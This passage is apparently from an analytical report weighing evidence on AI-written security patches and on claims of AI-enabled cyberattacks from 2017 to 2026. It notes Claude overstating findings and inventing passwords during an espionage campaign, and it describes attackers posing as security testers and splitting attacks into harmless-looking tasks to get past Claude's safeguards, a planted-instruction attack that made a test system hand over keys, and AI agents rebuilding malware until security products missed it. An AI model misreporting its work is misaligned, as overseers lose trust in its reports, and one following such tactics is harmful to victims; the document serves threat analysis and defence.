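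Both sides have conceded part of the other's case. Trail of Bits stated that its figure is far too generous as a measure of repair, since blocking one exploit does not fix a flaw. 1Password accepted in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, but defended them as plausible working conditions, since a developer might keep the default settings, limit costs or misunderstand the flaw. Testing under those conditions is reasonable, but the results reflect how the tools cope with bad instructions as well as how well they write patches. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that wrong guidance significantly lowered the success rate, and that better prompts raised it without eliminating new security problems.

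Both parties have an interest in the results. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI, whose model was one of the two in the study, and 1Password sells security software. The choice of vulnerabilities also limits what both figures can show. 1Password released 6,480 patches, but they all concern the same six flaws, much as SRI's 130 chances of detection in the Safeguard study came from only five records. 1Password said clearly that it had studied complex vulnerabilities, but Wheeler notes that news reports often left this out. Many flaws need changes to only a few neighbouring lines, and AI tends to do much better on those.

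A third test, PatchBench, gave a result between the two. This 2026 benchmark, which Wheeler also describes, has 213 tasks in C and C++ programs. It guards against memorised fixes and checks that a patch removes the flaw without breaking the program. AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best one solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks (31%) were not solved by any system. PatchBench is probably the best of the three guides to ordinary use, because it covers many more vulnerabilities than 1Password's study and applies a stricter test than Trail of Bits' count.

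None of these percentages shows whether people would do better. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, makes this point best, with two cases from the study where one could check the first human fix. One was in the Linux kernel and the other in the web server freenginx, and both fixes were defective. Two cases are too few to estimate a human success rate, but they show that 100% is the wrong standard.

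For a maintainer, the time needed to check AI patches matters as much as how often they work. 1Password's researchers argue that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a correct one. If so, a tool whose patches are right half the time may save little work on such flaws. It would save more on simple flaws, but at curl those were already quick to fix, and most of the time went into deciding whether the report described a vulnerability.

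## Claims about attacks carried out by AI, 2017 to 2026

A program that finds flaws for maintainers can also find them for attackers. In February 2017, six months after DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, researchers met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. Forecasts and reports of AI attacks have been harder to check than most claims about defence, because the criminals and spies who know what happened rarely publish their results.

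### The forecasts of 2018

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to weaken the tradeoff between how many people attackers can target and how effective each attack is. Phishing, sending fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money, can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores the messages, because sending millions costs little. A message written for one person works better but takes skilled labour. If AI could do that labour, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk, and more people could afford to attack.

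At the time, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. The only public examples were experiments by security researchers, such as a program that wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests and got many people to click on a link. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. This forecast was hard to check because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, investigators may not be able to tell whether a phishing campaign was carried out by AI, a person or simple automation.

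They also described eight kinds of cyber attack, limiting themselves to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They did not present the list as definite predictions. Much of the evidence for checking it comes from Anthropic, which bans accounts that use its Claude models for attacks and publishes some of what it learns. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

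| Scenario from 2018 | Did it happen? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing and impersonation | Yes | Attackers were trying to write phishing messages with chatbots by March 2025, and one group had automated most of its phishing by 2026 |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | Yes | An espionage group did this with Claude in September 2025, and others used it to find previously unknown flaws in 2026 |
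| Hacking that adapts and avoids detection | Yes | AI carried out most steps of several break-ins in September 2025 and rebuilt detected malware in 2026 |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes, mostly by other means | In 2026 an attacker planted instructions that made an AI company's test system hand over its access keys, whereas the 2018 list stressed corrupted training data |
| Choosing victims by machine learning | Partly | Attackers used AI to build target lists in 2026, but not clearly to estimate victims' wealth |
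| Copying a model by questioning it | Partly | In 2026 Anthropic reported illicit distillation, which trains one model on another's answers |
| Automating criminals' office work | Partly | A criminal used a stolen AI key to develop a shop for stolen card data in 2026 |
| Floods of human-like fake visitors | Not clearly documented | A website's owner would find them hard to tell from a real crowd |

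Most of this evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, after the five-year period had ended. Attackers may have started earlier, because each date marks when good evidence appeared, not when the first attack happened.

One detailed prediction proved accurate. Brundage and colleagues noted that anyone could check a file against more than 60 security tools on a public website, and that AI could use the results to find the version of a malicious program that best escaped detection. In 2026 Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

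Brundage and colleagues also imagined organised criminals using flaws found by AI to infect hundreds of millions of devices with ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay. No known attack resembles this scenario.

### The 80% figure for ransomware

In April 2025 a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management claimed that AI was already behind most ransomware. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 (80.83%) of 2,811 attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024 to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells security products.

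The 2,272 attacks are the total recorded for eight groups. The table lists each group with the source that the working paper cites for it.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article with the headline that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
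| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of detecting the group's ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | Web page about an attack on an events company |
| Funksec | 74 | Security company's article on "AI-powered ransomware" |
| Total | 2,272 | |

The paper's title made a claim about attacks, but Siegel and colleagues labelled whole groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack. If AI had helped with only one in ten of those attacks, the true share would have been about 8%, but this method would still have given 81%. Only the source for Funksec describes AI-powered ransomware in its title, and that group accounts for 2.6% of the attacks.

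The paper also presented WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both were programs from 2017 that spread by themselves without any AI.

The figure nevertheless circulated for months. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, then dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense without proof, and that Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, mocked the methods. Techzine reported that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in early November 2025 and announced that a revised version was in preparation.

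That year security analysts also mistook an experiment for a real attack. Researchers at New York University had built "Ransomware 3.0", a prototype that used a language model to carry out much of a ransomware attack. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* describes how analysts found the program and raised the alarm, although it does not work outside a laboratory.

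### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's claim about a single operation was much better documented. In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that a group it attributed to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. It spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts, notified the victims and published its report in November.

The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms testing defences. A framework they had built divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Several copies of Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People had to approve moving from surveying a target to attacking it, using stolen passwords on further systems, and the final choice of data to take.

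Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which reached several per second, faster than a person could type them. But there is no standard unit of tactical work. In two examples in Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to six hours while a person spent two to 20 minutes reviewing the results, so the human share of the time was about 3% to 5%. Both measures leave out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did this part and that it was the hardest, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

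The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. CyberScoop opened its article by reporting that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches, which confuses attempts with successes.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent these mistakes, which make its model look less capable.

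Critics objected that outsiders could verify very little. Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can search for in their logs. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing products could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had intervened. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research laboratories.

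The objections cast more doubt on how much Claude contributed than on whether the campaign took place. Anthropic could read the operators' requests, whereas Siegel and colleagues had inferred the use of AI from a group's name. The attribution to China is harder to assess. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and the fact that the operators kept office hours and did not work at weekends or on a Chinese holiday, but he withheld other evidence. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice them, and suggested they may have wanted attention.

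### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's next major report, published in September 2026, covered operations that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises four of them.

| Operator | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
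| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company, access to a retailer's systems, and citizens' records from a government agency |
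| One French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Break-ins at four or more websites, and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |

Anthropic concluded that the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An activist attacked a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, using an exploit that Claude had helped develop.

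These results are easier to check than those of the 2025 report because Anthropic published indicators of compromise with several of the cases. In a July 2026 report, Microsoft had also described the method the Russian group used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi, so a second company had seen part of the same activity.

CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's main conclusion as being that state hackers had lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. The activist's results support this, but nobody knows how far the people in these cases would have got without AI. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable cases, so they are not a guide to what attackers typically do.

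### Banned accounts and breach statistics

A larger sample supports more modest claims. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the attackers used Claude for preparation, and about 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

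Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the increase. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, and the score measures how worrying an account's activity is, not whether its attacks succeeded.

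Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses an earlier version of this analysis. The median technique for which attackers sought AI help was already used by 55 known malicious programs. Less than 2.5% of the observations concerned techniques with one known example or none. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security blogger's account of the full report, adds that the analysis covered 793 attackers and rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk. Verizon concluded that AI had so far mainly automated and scaled up familiar methods. The analysis covers accounts from March 2025 to February 2026, so it leaves out later activity such as the French-speaking activist's campaign in the spring.

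The best-known figure in the Verizon report counts breaches that began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, whether or not they used AI. Such breaches were 31% of those it studied, up from 20% a year earlier, and exploiting flaws was now the most common way in. But Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), put the 31% in the same sentence as a claim that AI was accelerating attacks. CGTN (2026), a Chinese broadcaster, then reported that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen passwords. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency response team, made a similar mistake in a headline, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), which attached the 31% to AI-assisted attacks.

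IBM (2026) studied breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 and found that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware. This was 56% more than a year earlier, which implies a previous share of about 16%. IBM's announcement does not explain how the organisations knew that an attacker had used AI. A victim may recognise a fake video of a manager, but can rarely tell who or what wrote a piece of malware.

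IBM also reported that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The difference does not establish that AI made the breaches more expensive, because AI attacks were especially common in financial services and energy, and the average breach in financial services cost $6.3 million.

### Why incident reports miss AI

Investigators usually see only what an attacker left on the victim's computers. A phishing message, a stolen password or an exploit can look the same whether a person or a model was responsible. Verizon, which collects data from almost a hundred organisations, says it often lacks specific details because victims are secretive and investigations are difficult.

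Suppose that investigators recognise AI in only 1% of the attacks that used it, and find none in 100 attacks. The probability of that result is about 67% if 40 of the attacks used AI and about 95% if five did. Finding none is therefore only 1.4 times as likely in the second case, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of how many attacks use AI. It also doesn't support a figure as high as 80%.

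AI companies have better evidence because they can see the requests, but only those sent to their own models. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on a private computer has no account for a company to ban. The French-speaking activist hid among legitimate users by running the whole campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The number of accounts a company bans therefore also depends on how hard it looks and how well attackers hide.

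Laboratory tests have the opposite weakness, because they measure what a model can do but not whether anyone is using it that way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network every time. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, however, the attackers used weaker Claude models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, which have additional safeguards.

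Real attackers often need much less skill than the hardest tests require. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with passwords or access keys that someone had already exposed. One operator searched 1.8 million Android apps for such keys. AI made this work cheaper and faster, and tests of difficult hacking don't measure that change.

In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argued that even people who think AI is currently poor at hacking should not expect it to stay that way, and the 2026 cases support his argument.

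### What errors cost an attacker

Attackers who do not care which victim they compromise can tolerate many failures. If each of 30 attempts has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 79%. A detector that caught only 5% of intrusions would be of little use to a defender. Attempts are also cheap, and attackers who run their agents on stolen keys do not pay for the computing.

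An attacker can also ignore doubtful results. If a model reports 100 possible ways into different companies, an opportunistic thief can try the ten most promising and skip the rest, but a security officer who ignores 90 of 100 alarms may miss a break-in.

Results invented by an AI still take time to check. A machine can test a stolen password by trying to log in, but the attempt usually has to be made on the victim's network, where each failure may leave an audit record. A researcher checking a reported flaw avoids this risk by running a program on a private computer. Intrusion detectors have looked for repeated failed logins since the 1980s.

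If Claude reports 100 passwords, 80 of them wrong, and trying each wrong one has an independent 1% chance of prompting someone to investigate, the chance of at least one investigation is about 55%. The real risk depends on the security officer, who may ignore these alarms because most others are false. Noise can also expose an attacker to the AI company, as in the 2025 campaign, when Anthropic eventually detected the attackers through their sustained activity.

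Attackers have begun to do more of their testing privately. The Chinese-speaking group tested its exploits on its own copies of security products and revised them until they worked. In one month, a single automated process produced more than a dozen possible new flaws. Private testing filters out invented flaws without alerting anyone, but it can't show whether a stolen password still works or whether a particular company has the vulnerable product.

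Making many attempts also helps less when the attacker wants one specific thing. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.
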